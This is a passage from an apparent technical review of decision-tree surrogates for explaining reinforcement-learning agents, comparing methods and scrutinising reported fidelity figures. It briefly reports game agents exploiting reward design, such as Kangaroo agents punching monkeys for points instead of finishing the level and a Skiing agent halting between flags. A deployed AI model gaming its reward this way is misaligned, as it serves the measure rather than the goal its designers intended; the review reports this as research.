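| Q*bert | 97.5 | 91.8 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| Space Invaders | 78.9 | 78.0 | 99.5 | 65.3 |
| Seaquest | 93.2 | 66.2 | 99.0 | 72.6 |
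| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7 | 88.1 | 99.9 | 85.5 |
| Asterix | 95.7 | 91.2 | 95.7 | 66.9 |
| Demon Attack | 87.7 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 64.6 |
| Boxing | 74.1 | 77.6 | 58.0 | 76.2 |

Without sticky actions, the trees match the agent on at least 87% of held-out frames in eleven of the games. Sticky actions lower this match rate in every game except Boxing, with the largest drop in Seaquest.

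The results on new games without sticky actions look even better, and Sieusahai and Guzdial take them as evidence that the trees generalise, but these results may not come from the same kind of tree. The article also reports cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct action a low probability. A fully grown tree gives its chosen action a probability of 1, so every mistake receives the maximum penalty, about 34.5 at the software's usual settings. In Boxing with sticky actions, the tree is wrong in 23.8% of new frames, which gives 0.238 · 34.5 = 8.2, the published cross-entropy. Without sticky actions it is wrong in 42.0%, which should give 14.5, but the published value is 1.33. The figures without sticky actions therefore probably come from another model, perhaps the ensemble of 100 trees that appears later in the article.

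The new games may also closely resemble the recorded ones when they differ only in the number of idle steps. The last column is therefore the better guide, with values from 64.6% in Demon Attack to 98.5% in Ms. Pac-Man.

Sieusahai and Guzdial included Demon Attack and Boxing because their graphics break the method's assumptions. In Demon Attack, sprites have several colours, so the program splits one creature into several objects. In Boxing, the moving arms keep producing new shapes, and each shape counts as a new sprite that appears in only a few frames. The tree also has only each boxer's coordinates, but the best move depends on the distance between the boxers. The Unity scene would be even harder, because the method, like template matching, assumes graphics without perspective.

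The top three levels of the Breakout tree concern the paddle. One of its rules amounts to "if the paddle is already moving left, keep moving left". This predicts the next action well but doesn't explain it, since the paddle is moving left only because the agent chose to go left a moment earlier. The ball and paddle are the same colour, so when they touch, the program merges them into one sprite, which the tree treats as a separate object.

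The trees may be too large to read in full. Sieusahai and Guzdial used scikit-learn's default settings, which don't limit depth, and did not test the trees with people.

### Distances and other relations

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) adds the missing distances to the tree's inputs and builds the agent around these features instead of explaining an existing one. Its agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), choose actions based on a list of named objects and the relations between them.

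In the experiments, OCAtari reads the objects from the console's memory. A fixed set of functions then calculates relations such as the horizontal distance between two objects, an object's speed, or the point where a moving object will cross another's path. A network with two layers of 64 units learns by PPO to choose actions from these numbers. The VIPER algorithm then trains a decision tree to copy the network, and the tree replaces the network as the agent's policy.

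In the game Skiing, one rule has the agent steer right if its signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. CART would need many splits to approximate this comparison from the two positions alone. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as this distance from the inputs, the trees got worse in six of nine games, while the networks, which can compute distances from positions, got noticeably worse in only one.

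The table compares SCoBots with agents that learned from images through a convolutional network. All the agents trained with PPO on 20 million frames. "Guided" means people removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Image-based agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
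| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as the image-based agents in every game. This is broadly right, but guided SCoBots are clearly worse in Boxing. The comparison also depends on the version of the games. In an older version without sticky actions, the same type of image-based agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, far above any SCoBots result in the table. The article gives no SCoBots scores for that version.

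Much of the large gains from guidance in Skiing and Kangaroo came from extra rewards that the image-based agents did not receive. Kangaroo gives more reward for punching monkeys than for climbing up to rescue the young kangaroo, so unguided agents stay on the bottom floor and punch. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for approaching the young kangaroo, and the agents then completed the level. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for being near the flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed, which got it moving again.

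Named objects make such corrections easy because a person can write the reward in the same terms as the rules. They also make some faults visible. In Pong, the tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on its opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

SCoBots depend on a good object detector. To imitate a poor one, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object with a probability of 5% and shifted the positions by random errors of about three pixels. Agents trained this way did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, the test covered only the networks, not the trees, whose hard thresholds may be more sensitive to such errors.

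### Features named by a vision-language model

A person has to list the objects and relations for SCoBots. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) leaves most of this work to vision-language models. Its system, iTRACE, learned three tasks: Atari Skiing, a driving simulation called Highway, and BabyAI-GoToRedBall, in which the agent looks for a red ball on a grid.

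GPT-4o first receives a short task description and some sample images, then lists the features that matter for the next action. The researchers asked it 50 times and kept the most common answer. For Skiing, the list includes the skier's position and horizontal speed, and the positions of the nearest tree and the next gate's two poles. For BabyAI, it includes the ball's position, whether the ball is visible, and whether anything blocks the way ahead, to the left or to the right.

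Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a program that calculates these features from object outlines supplied by the Segment Anything Model (SAM). The researchers collected 50 programs per task, discarded those that crashed or returned the same values for every image, and found the largest group with identical outputs. This group contained 72% of the programs in Skiing, but only 4%, or two of the 50, in BabyAI and Highway. The iTRACE paper attributes the low agreement mainly to different ways of scaling distances, but two matching programs are still weak evidence that the features are correct.

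Running SAM at every step would make training too slow, so a small convolutional network learns to reproduce the program's output from 7,000 images. In Skiing, the network is about 20,000 times as fast as the program. Its errors are small for most features, but one feature in Highway has a large error. The order of the feature list suggests that this is the position of the car ahead, which is nearly essential for driving. The researchers measured these errors against the program's output, not the true positions, so the network can score well even if it copies the program's mistakes.

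iTRACE then trains a tree directly as the policy. PPO adjusts a model by following gradients, but the answer to an ordinary threshold test jumps from no to yes and has no useful gradient. iTRACE therefore takes the gradients from a smooth version of each test,

y = σ( α·(w·xₖ − b) ),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The feature xₖ is the one with the largest weight w at that node, b sets the threshold, and α controls how sharply the value changes around it. When the tree is in use, each node is a plain yes-or-no test on one feature. Each leaf holds linear formulas that give the probability of every action, much as ORCAID's leaves hold a formula for a continuous action.

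In one BabyAI example, the agent turns left when no wall is close and no ball is visible. One would expect a similar search rule from the Unity agent when the box is out of view. In another BabyAI example, the agent moves forward when a wall is on its left, the way ahead is free and the ball is in front of it.

Because the tree is the policy, there is no need to measure how well it copies another model. But the network that turns images into features is still opaque. If it fails to detect the ball, the tree will work as designed but apply the rule for "no ball visible" when the ball is in view.

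According to the paper, the trees outperformed an ordinary neural network using the same features in all three tasks, and did almost as well as a convolutional network trained on the images. The study did not test whether people understand the trees. The researchers also had to adapt the code for speeds by hand.

### Shapley values

The features so far describe the scene. Other methods start from numbers inside the agent's network and use Shapley values to measure how much each one contributed to a decision. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. For a team N of n members, member i receives

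φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|!·(n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where C runs over all groups without i, |C| is the number of members in C, and v(C) is what C would earn on its own. In other words, the members join one at a time, and φᵢ is the average amount that i adds over all possible orders.

For an agent, the members are the input features and v is the probability of an action. Shapley values avoid a weakness of object removal, which makes two pellets seem unimportant if either one is enough to attract Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man goes left with a probability of 0.9 if at least one pellet is on the left, and 0.1 otherwise. Whichever pellet joins first adds 0.8 and the other adds 0. Each pellet comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4.

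A network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so v(C) requires a substitute for the missing features. One solution is to average the agent's output over all the states it visits in which the known features have the same values. This avoids impossible inputs, such as a cylinder floating without its box. The number of feature groups doubles with each added feature and reaches 65,536 for sixteen features, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from samples.

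Exact Shapley values can be calculated quickly for decision trees. Sieusahai and Guzdial used them to test whether their trees depend on the same sprites as the agent. They fitted an ensemble of 100 trees and found the 10% of sprites in each frame with the highest Shapley values. They then created 800 variants by giving these sprites positions and speeds from other frames, and kept the variant that most reduced the ensemble's confidence in its original prediction.

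Given the altered states, the agents changed their actions in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 40.6% in Asterix to 94.6% in Ms. Pac-Man. Sieusahai and Guzdial interpret this as strong agreement between trees and agents. But they report no comparison with randomly chosen sprites, and an agent that reacts to any unfamiliar frame would also change its action often.

### Rules over sixteen unnamed features

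SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values to choose the examples for a surrogate. It was at first limited to simple tasks with two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), Qian, Nguyen and colleagues extended it to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with nine actions and Road Runner with 18. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and A2C.

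A convolutional network compresses four stacked frames of 84×84 pixels into 16 numbers. The program records 1,000 episodes and calculates the 16 Shapley values for each state, which form its Shapley vector. It then uses k-means, which groups vectors around shared centres, to sort the Shapley vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.

For every pair of clusters, the program looks for a boundary point, a recorded vector X that is about equally far from both centres μᵢ and μⱼ. It chooses the X that minimises

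| ‖X − μᵢ‖² − ‖X − μⱼ‖² |.

Ms. Pac-Man's nine clusters form 36 pairs and so give 36 boundary points, while Road Runner has 153. The program queries the agent for its action in the state behind each point. This step is the "RL-guided labeling" of the title. The original SILVER inferred the action from the clusters, which is ambiguous with more than two actions. Finally, the program fits a tree to the labelled states.

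The result for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man includes this rule:

- If Feature 12 ≤ 14173.283, Feature 4 ≤ 2304.729 and Feature 2 ≤ 6694.608, choose action 7.

A reader can apply the rule to a list of 16 numbers but can't tell from the rule whether Pac-Man is running from a ghost or heading for a pellet. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope that vision-language models will supply meaningful features.

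One advantage of the numbers over features such as South_Platform is that the agent's own network computes them. The Unity agents already have layers of 16 units, so one could fit trees to those units without changing the agents, but the rules would be just as hard to interpret.

The choice of boundary points is questionable too. K-means doesn't use the agent's actions, so a cluster may not correspond to a single action. A vector can also be equally far from two centres without being close to either. For the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, the logistic regression fitted to the 36 points covers only four of the nine actions. The other five apparently never occur among the labels. If so, a tree fitted to the same points can't choose them.

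Qian and colleagues had the surrogates play the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree for the PPO agent scored slightly higher than the agent itself, while the surrogates for DQN and A2C scored slightly lower than the agents they were modeled on. In Road Runner, the trees for DQN and A2C scored slightly higher than the agents, and all surrogates for PPO scored lower. Trees generally did better than linear and logistic regression.

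A surrogate can score well without explaining its agent well. The tree for the DQN agent in Road Runner outscored the agent but chose the same action in only 54.7% of states, so it was in effect following a different policy. The logistic regression for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action as its agent in 82.9% of states but scored poorly.

In the human study, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning received states from Ms. Pac-Man and the tree for the PPO agent. Over four trials, they had to work out which action the tree would choose, and then rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues conclude that the method improves human understanding of the agent's behaviour. The task can't establish that, because participants could answer correctly by comparing numbers with thresholds. A better test would be to have them predict the agent's action from the screen.

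*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary points used in Qian's earlier work. It fits its surrogates to all the recorded states and actions, as the Unity method does, and uses Shapley values only to describe which features matter. Trees again did better than the two kinds of regression in most settings. Such comparisons need care, because the A2C agent in Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action throughout its recording and a tree with a single leaf would copy it perfectly.

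*ReShap* still uses 16 unnamed features, but it uses a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to put the rules into sentences. These can make a tree easier to read. However, they can't show what feature 12, for example, responds to unless the language model has evidence from the images, and fluent wording might hide that this evidence is missing.

### Filters as true-or-false facts

Convolutional filters are more closely connected to the image than the units of later layers. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) turns each filter into a true-or-false fact by reducing its feature map to one number, which measures the overall size of its activations, and comparing that number with a threshold. A learning algorithm then finds combinations of facts that predict the network's output and writes them as logical rules, such as "class A if filter 12 is active and filter 30 is not".

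These rules have the same problem as Feature 12. *NeSyFOLD* (2023), by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, addresses it by naming the filters. For each filter, the program selects the images that activate it most strongly and compares the active area with segmentation masks. If the area mostly overlaps with beds, the program names the filter "bed", and a rule might then read "bedroom if bed and not bathtub". It gives a combined name to a filter that responds to several kinds of object.

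Both works deal with image classifiers, not agents. Converting feature maps to facts would cause trouble for an agent that steers, because a filter that responds to the Unity box has about the same total activation whether the box is on the left or on the right. The fact "box" would be true in both cases, so no rule could determine which way the agent should turn. A classifier rarely needs this information, since the position of the bed doesn't affect whether a room is a bedroom.

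One could keep the position by measuring each filter separately in each region of the view. The "Simple" Unity network has 32 filters in its last convolutional layer, so a grid of nine regions would produce 288 facts such as "box filter active in the South". One could name the filters using the simulator's labels. Rules built from these facts would resemble those of Hachaj and Piekarczyk, but they would describe the network's response to the box instead of the box itself. They would not include attribution, so an active filter could appear in a rule even if it had no effect on the later layers.

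### The approaches side by side

| Approach | What a rule mentions | Labels needed | New agent needed? | Role of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hachaj and Piekarczyk | An object class's share of the attribution in a region | Class of every pixel | No | Weights the pixels |
| Hachaj and Piekarczyk, unweighted | An object class's share of a region's area | Class of every pixel | No | None |
| Sieusahai and Guzdial | Positions and speeds of sprites | None | No | None in the rules |
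| SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues | Distances and other relations between named objects | List of objects with their properties | Yes | None |
| iTRACE | Features chosen by a vision-language model | None by hand, but language models and SAM must supply them | Yes | None |
| SILVER with RL-guided labeling, Qian and colleagues | Numbered features from the network | None | Only if the network has no small layer to use | Chooses the tree's training examples |
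| *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues | Numbered features from the network | None | Only if the network has no small layer to use | Describes the features after the fact |
| *ERIC* | Numbered filters, active or not | None | No | None |
| *NeSyFOLD* | Filters named after objects, active or not | Segmentation masks for sample images | No | None |

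## How closely the tree matches the agent

Hachaj and Piekarczyk used leave-one-out testing on each agent's 1,000 frames to measure how often the trees choose the same actions as the network. Each tree learned from 999 frames and predicted the network's choice in the remaining one.

### The Unity results

The article pools an agent's three trees into one figure:

accuracy = (C_move + C_turn + C_jump) / 3,000,

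where each C counts the frames in which that tree agreed with the network. The table compares the unweighted variant, which ignores the attribution map, with the best of the 24 weighted settings for each agent.

| Camera resolution | "Simple", unweighted | "Simple", best weighted | Gain | "Nature", unweighted | "Nature", best weighted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 0.945 | 0.959 | 0.014 | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.003 |
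| 56×56 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.023 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.020 |
| 64×64 | 0.963 | 0.982 | 0.019 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.017 |
| 96×96 | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.011 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.015 |
| 128×128 | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.003 | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.007 |
| 192×192 | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.013 | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.011 |

Most of the agreement between the tree and the agent comes from the object labels and the grid. Adding the attribution map raises agreement by 0.003 to 0.023. For the "Simple" agent, the map reduces wrong predictions from 117 to 48 out of 3,000 at 56×56, but only from 99 to 90 at 128×128.

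With the strongest filter in the experiment (α = 5 and t = 0.5), the trees match the network less closely than the unweighted trees do for all twelve agents, by between 0.002 and 0.116. This is probably because such a filter empties many regions, so the tree no longer receives any information about the objects there.

The article's abstract gives an accuracy of 0.945 to 0.968, depending on the network design, but the best results in its tables range from 0.922 to 0.984. The abstract seems to combine the lowest of the best results for "Simple" with the highest result given for "Nature" in the discussion, which omits the 0.973 for "Nature" at 56×56.

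### Why the test is too easy

A camera image hardly changes from one frame to the next. When frame 500 is the test case, the tree has already learned from frames 499 and 501, which show almost the same view and usually the same action. Leave-one-out testing therefore measures how well a tree fills a one-frame gap in a recording after training on the rest of it. A predictor that ignores the image could also do well. If each output keeps its setting for 25 frames on average, copying the previous frame's action would be right 96% of the time.

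The recording may also contain few different situations, since it is one continuous run and the article doesn't give the number of episodes. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) used far more data, fitting its trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and measuring fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs. Sieusahai and Guzdial tested their Atari trees on separate games, and agreement fell below 70% in some of the games with sticky actions.

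The Unity article also lacks a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common action. Suppose an agent moves forward in 80% of frames, doesn't turn in 75% and stays on the ground in 95%. Always guessing these three options would give a pooled accuracy of 0.83, and a tree with an accuracy of 0.96 would remove about three quarters of the baseline's errors. If the baseline were 0.95, the same tree would remove only a fifth of them.

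Pooling can hide a complete failure on the action that matters most. Suppose an agent jumps in 50 of 1,000 frames and the jump tree never predicts a jump. The tree still agrees with the network in the other 950 frames. If the other two trees each agree with the network in 970 frames, the pooled accuracy is 0.963, the same as the figure for the unweighted "Simple" trees at 64×64. Separate figures for each output, and for jumps in particular, would show whether this happened.

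The pooled figure can also understate how often the trees get the full combination of actions wrong, because an agent carries out all three choices at once. At an accuracy of 0.96, the trees make 120 errors across the 3,000 choices in 1,000 frames. Those errors affect 4% to 12% of frames, depending on how often they coincide.

Hachaj and Piekarczyk measured all 24 weighted settings on the same frames and highlighted the best one, while the unweighted variant had only one result. The highest of 24 results tends to be partly due to luck. For "Simple" at 128×128, raising t from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the accuracy from 0.970 to 0.955. This drop of 0.015 is larger than the gain from attribution for seven of the twelve agents.

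A fairer comparison uses one setting for every agent. With the plain map (α = 1, t = 0), the weighted trees beat the unweighted ones for ten of the twelve agents, and the average gain over all twelve is 0.008 instead of 0.013. The weighted trees do worse for "Simple" at 128×128 and "Nature" at 48×48, the two agents with the smallest gains in the table. If the map made no difference, ten or more wins out of twelve would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The map therefore probably helps the trees match the network, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

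### How a map can reveal the action

An attribution map computed for the agent's chosen action can reveal that action to the tree. For example, suppose the box and the floor each cover half of the South region in two frames, but the agent jumps in one and stays on the ground in the other because of a detail the region-class features miss. The map for "jump" might give the box 0.9 and the floor 0.1, while the map for "stay on the ground" reverses these values.

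The box covers the same area in both frames, but if the program uses the map for the chosen option, South_Platform is 0.9 in the frame with the jump and 0.1 in the other. A single test on this feature separates the two frames, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent jumps when there is more of the box in front of it. The tree has only recovered the agent's choice, because that choice determined the feature's value.

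Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, analyse this problem, called label leakage, for classifiers. They call an attribution method class-dependent if its scores change with the class being explained, and give Grad-CAM as an example. They prove that when such a method explains the true label, the features it ranks highest can predict that label better than all the features together, because the method gives low scores to evidence against the label. In their example, leaving the word "denies" out of "denies chest pain" makes a patient's 55% chance of returning to hospital look like 80%.

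Jethani and colleagues tested attribution methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. On all three, many class-dependent methods led to better predictions from their top features than from the complete input. This mostly did not happen with two methods the team designed to preserve the probabilities of all classes. Limited training data might also make a model predict better from a few features, but the gain with class-dependent methods seemed too large to explain that way.

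A map for the true label uses information from outside the image, but a map for the network's own choice is computed from the image alone. Jethani and colleagues prove that maps of the second kind can't, on average, yield better predictions than the full input. The proof doesn't cover the Unity agent's tree, which receives 36 shares instead of the full image. Those shares can carry information from the map about the network's choice that the objects' areas don't contain.

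The dark areas of an attribution map can also carry information. *Hide&Seek* (2026) discusses systems in which one network selects features and another makes a prediction from them. The first network can learn to select a particular feature for each class, whatever its value, so that the feature's position reveals the class. Nobody trains Grad-CAM to signal the class to a decision tree, but a mask can carry such information without training. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) points out that masking an image with an attribution map adds the map's information about the class to the image. In the Unity method, all four features of a region are zero when the map is dark there, and a tree can test for that.

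The Unity article does not make clear which option its maps explain. Its pseudocode runs the network on an image, stores the "classification results" as C, and computes a map for each c in C. Read literally, c is the option the network chose. However, a comment there says the loop runs over the network's outputs, and the general Grad-CAM formula uses c for any class. The feature names, such as South_Platform, do not include an option, so each tree apparently uses one map per frame. That map could be for the chosen option or for a fixed one, such as "jump" in every frame. Hachaj and Piekarczyk's published code should show which reading is right.

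Computing the map for a fixed option would remove this route for leakage, because the map would not depend on the agent's decision. Jethani and colleagues also consider this a sound use of class-dependent methods, for example to find what raises or lowers the probability of one particular outcome. The map would still depend on the network's internal state, so the features would describe more than the scene.

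The unweighted trees use no attribution maps, so leakage of the agent's action through the maps can't explain their accuracy of 0.911 to 0.967. Leakage affects only the gain from attribution, which is the only result that supports using Grad-CAM. The gain is small, which suggests that the maps don't completely reveal the action, but a small leak would be enough to produce a gain of that size.

Some methods avoid the problem by design. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives the conditions that a feature selection must meet to be free of leakage and presents SUWR, a method that provably meets them. Using SUWR here would mean replacing Grad-CAM, whereas fixing the option only changes which score the program differentiates.

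### Rebuilding actions from attributions

If attribution maps explain an agent's choices, a reader should be able to work out those choices from the maps. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test attribution methods in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They computed attributions for every available action, so the agent's choice didn't determine which map they used.

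Each object in the image then votes for the action for which it has the highest attribution:

G(i) = the action a with the largest g(i, a),

where g(i, a) is the attribution of object i for action a. A pellet to the left of Pac-Man, for example, should vote for "left". The action with the most votes is the reconstruction, and the agreement score is the share of frames in which it matches the agent's action. Like a surrogate's accuracy, this is a fidelity, but a fixed voting rule takes the place of a trained tree.

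Chen and colleagues found that objects far from Pac-Man often had high attributions, although altering these objects rarely changed the agent's action. They therefore limited the influence of distant objects in two ways. One counts only votes from objects within a maximum distance λ. The other counts all votes but multiplies each by exp(−r²), where r is the object's distance from Pac-Man. If r is measured in squares of the maze, a pellet one square away has a weight of 0.37 and a pellet two squares away has 0.02, so the nearest objects almost always determine the result.

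The experiments compared five attribution methods on a simplified Pac-Man, whose agent receives a grid of object positions, and on image-based agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout. They used 7,419 frames from 30 matches of the simplified game and 6,000 frames from 20 matches of each of the others. Occlusion, which replaces one object or input value at a time and measures the change in the output, gave the best agreement between tree and agent in most cases. The other four methods were SARFA, which also perturbs the input, and three gradient-based methods, which generally did worse. Occlusion also did better than an earlier agent with built-in attention.

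Grad-CAM was not among the five, so the study gives only indirect evidence about the Unity maps. Its results suggest that a region-based occlusion map would be worth comparing with Grad-CAM. They also suggest explaining an action's softmax probability rather than its raw score, because attributions for the probability rebuilt the agent's actions better.

The scores share a weakness with the Unity results because Chen and colleagues chose the attribution method and λ that gave the highest agreement on the same frames they used to report it. They also built knowledge of each game into the distance measure. In Breakout, for example, a brick's distance is one plus the number of bricks between it and the agent. A high agreement score therefore depends on a good choice of distance as well as good attributions.

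Chen and colleagues also applied the test to Pac-Man agents at four stages of training. An agent that never won already had an agreement score for ghosts close to that of well-trained agents, but its score for food was lower. They infer that agents learn to avoid ghosts before they learn to collect food.

### From recorded frames to play

All these figures measure agreement on frames recorded while the agent was in control. If a tree were in control and turned the wrong way, it could lose sight of the box and reach a view that isn't in the recording.

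*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how such errors can build up. A copy that errs with probability ε in the situations its expert meets can make up to T²ε errors over T steps when it is in control. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors. This is the worst case, and fewer errors build up in tasks where an agent can easily recover.

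In one of their experiments, a program learned from a human player to steer a kart along a track floating in space. Each lap produced about 1,000 training examples, as many as there are frames in a Unity recording. Adding more of the human's laps did not reduce the number of the program's falls, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover.

The other experiment used Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the copy never learned what to do when standing right in front of one and often got stuck there. The Unity trees could fail in the same way. The agents jump at the right moment, so the recordings may contain few frames of an agent standing against the box after missing its jump.

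### DAgger and VIPER

Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, which ORCAID also uses, to collect the missing examples. In each round, the current tree controls the system, the trained agent supplies the right action for every situation the tree reaches, and a new tree learns from all the examples so far. DAgger then selects the tree that does best in validation.

Under certain conditions, the extra cost then grows with u·T·ε instead of T²·ε. Here ε is the error rate on the collected data, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a single error can ruin the rest of the episode, u may be as large as T, in which case the advantage disappears.

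On the kart track, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Mario, where a level is about 4,250 units long, DAgger's copies covered about 3,000 on average. They did slightly better when the expert kept control part of the time in early rounds, probably because the data then contained fewer examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

DAgger is useful for explanations as well as control. For example, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to fit a surrogate tree, then derives a description of the agent's behaviour from that tree.

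DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad, but some matter far more than others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) illustrates this with a corridor where the best policy goes left and takes an exit just before the end. In a version with 99 positions on each side, a copy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in 99 of its 100 steps but misses the exit and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right agrees in only one step but finds a different reward and earns more than 299 of a possible 300.

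Their algorithm, VIPER, extends DAgger by giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action would be costly. The weight of a situation s is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the reward the agent can expect if it follows its policy and min_a Q(s, a) is the reward after the worst available action. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to these weights and fits an ordinary CART tree to them.

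In Pong, VIPER's smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, while DAgger's had 7,967. The trees used the ball's position and speed and the paddle's movements, which a program had extracted from the images. VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that their balance of size and performance can be improved.

The Unity agents learned with PPO and have no Q-values for their actions. For such agents, Bastani and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with the logarithm of the action's probability. If the probabilities of left, right and no turn in one frame are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the frame's weight is ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95. If they are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37 in another frame, its weight is ln(0.37/0.30) = 0.21, so the first frame would count about nine times as much. These weights reflect the network's confidence, which is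 only a rough substitute for how much an error matters, since a network can be confident about a choice that hardly matters.

Better data can't make up for a tree that is too small. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a small tree copying a complex policy can perform poorly because it uses its few tests inefficiently. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees limited to 1,024 leaves did about as well as their teachers in most tasks but much worse in HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two simulated walking tasks. Bastani and colleagues nearly matched their network in HalfCheetah, with a reward of 4,014 against 4,189, but their tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

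### Iterative sampling with small trees

In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023), Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues tested whether better data can produce trees that are both small and successful. Their earlier trees, fitted to recordings of trained agents, had failed on some tasks, and the team identified two causes. A successful agent spends most of its time in a few situations, such as holding a pole upright, so these dominate the data. It also avoids bad situations, so the recordings don't show how to get out of them.

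Three ways of collecting 30,000 examples were compared. The first uses only recordings of the trained agent. The second queries the agent at random points in and around the range of states it visited. The third is iterative and starts with 20,000 recorded examples. In each round, it runs the tree with the highest reward so far, picks 1,000 of the states the tree reached, and adds them to the data with the agent's actions as the correct answers. This is close to DAgger, except that the highest-reward tree generates the new data.

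The trees took at most eight measured quantities per task, such as angles and speeds, as input instead of images. The table gives the smallest depth at which a tree solved each task, and ">10" means that no tree up to depth 10 succeeded. "Oblique" trees can combine several quantities in one test, like the slanted splits in ORCAID.

| Task | Recordings, CART | Recordings, oblique | Random points, oblique | Iterative, CART | Iterative, oblique |
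|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | >10 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CartPole swing-up | >10 | >10 | >10 | >10 | 7 |
| Lunar Lander | >10 | >10 | 2 | >10 | 2 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | >10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Only the iterative method with oblique trees solved all seven tasks. With CART, the type of tree the Unity method uses, collecting data iteratively improved the result only in Pendulum. Better data might therefore not be enough for the Unity agent, particularly for the turning tree, which has to compare the left side of the view with the right.

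Random points can describe impossible states or states the agent never visits. In Mountain Car, the trained network's policy had an odd region that the agent never reached during play. The random method sampled this region, so the trees included unnecessary tests to copy it. The iterative method avoids this problem but takes longer. A run on CartPole took about 2,040 seconds, compared with 187 for recordings alone.

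In most of the seven tasks, some trees earned more reward than the agents they copied, and in Lunar Lander the pruning experiments also produced a tree that did much better than its agent. These trees, like the Road Runner tree of Qian and colleagues, must differ from their agents somewhere. A tree could also describe the agent's normal behaviour well but fail in play because it can't recover from a rare mistake. A test of an explanation should therefore measure how often the tree and the agent agree in the situations the tree reaches, as well as how often the tree succeeds.

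### A test that would answer these objections

A stronger test of the Unity trees would use separate episodes from varied starting positions, for example 200 per agent. Researchers could fit the trees to 120 episodes, use 40 to choose α, t and tree depth, and calculate the final accuracy on the last 40. Because whole episodes stay together, no test frame would have a near-copy in the training data. Researchers should also calculate uncertainty from the variation between episodes, since frames within an episode are not independent.

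The evaluation would compare the trees with two simple baselines, one that always chooses the most common action and one that repeats the agent's previous action. It would report results for each output separately, along with the share of the agent's jumps that the tree predicts and the share of predicted jumps that the agent makes. These figures should come from trees with the same depth limit as the printed ones, so that they measure the accuracy of the rules people read.

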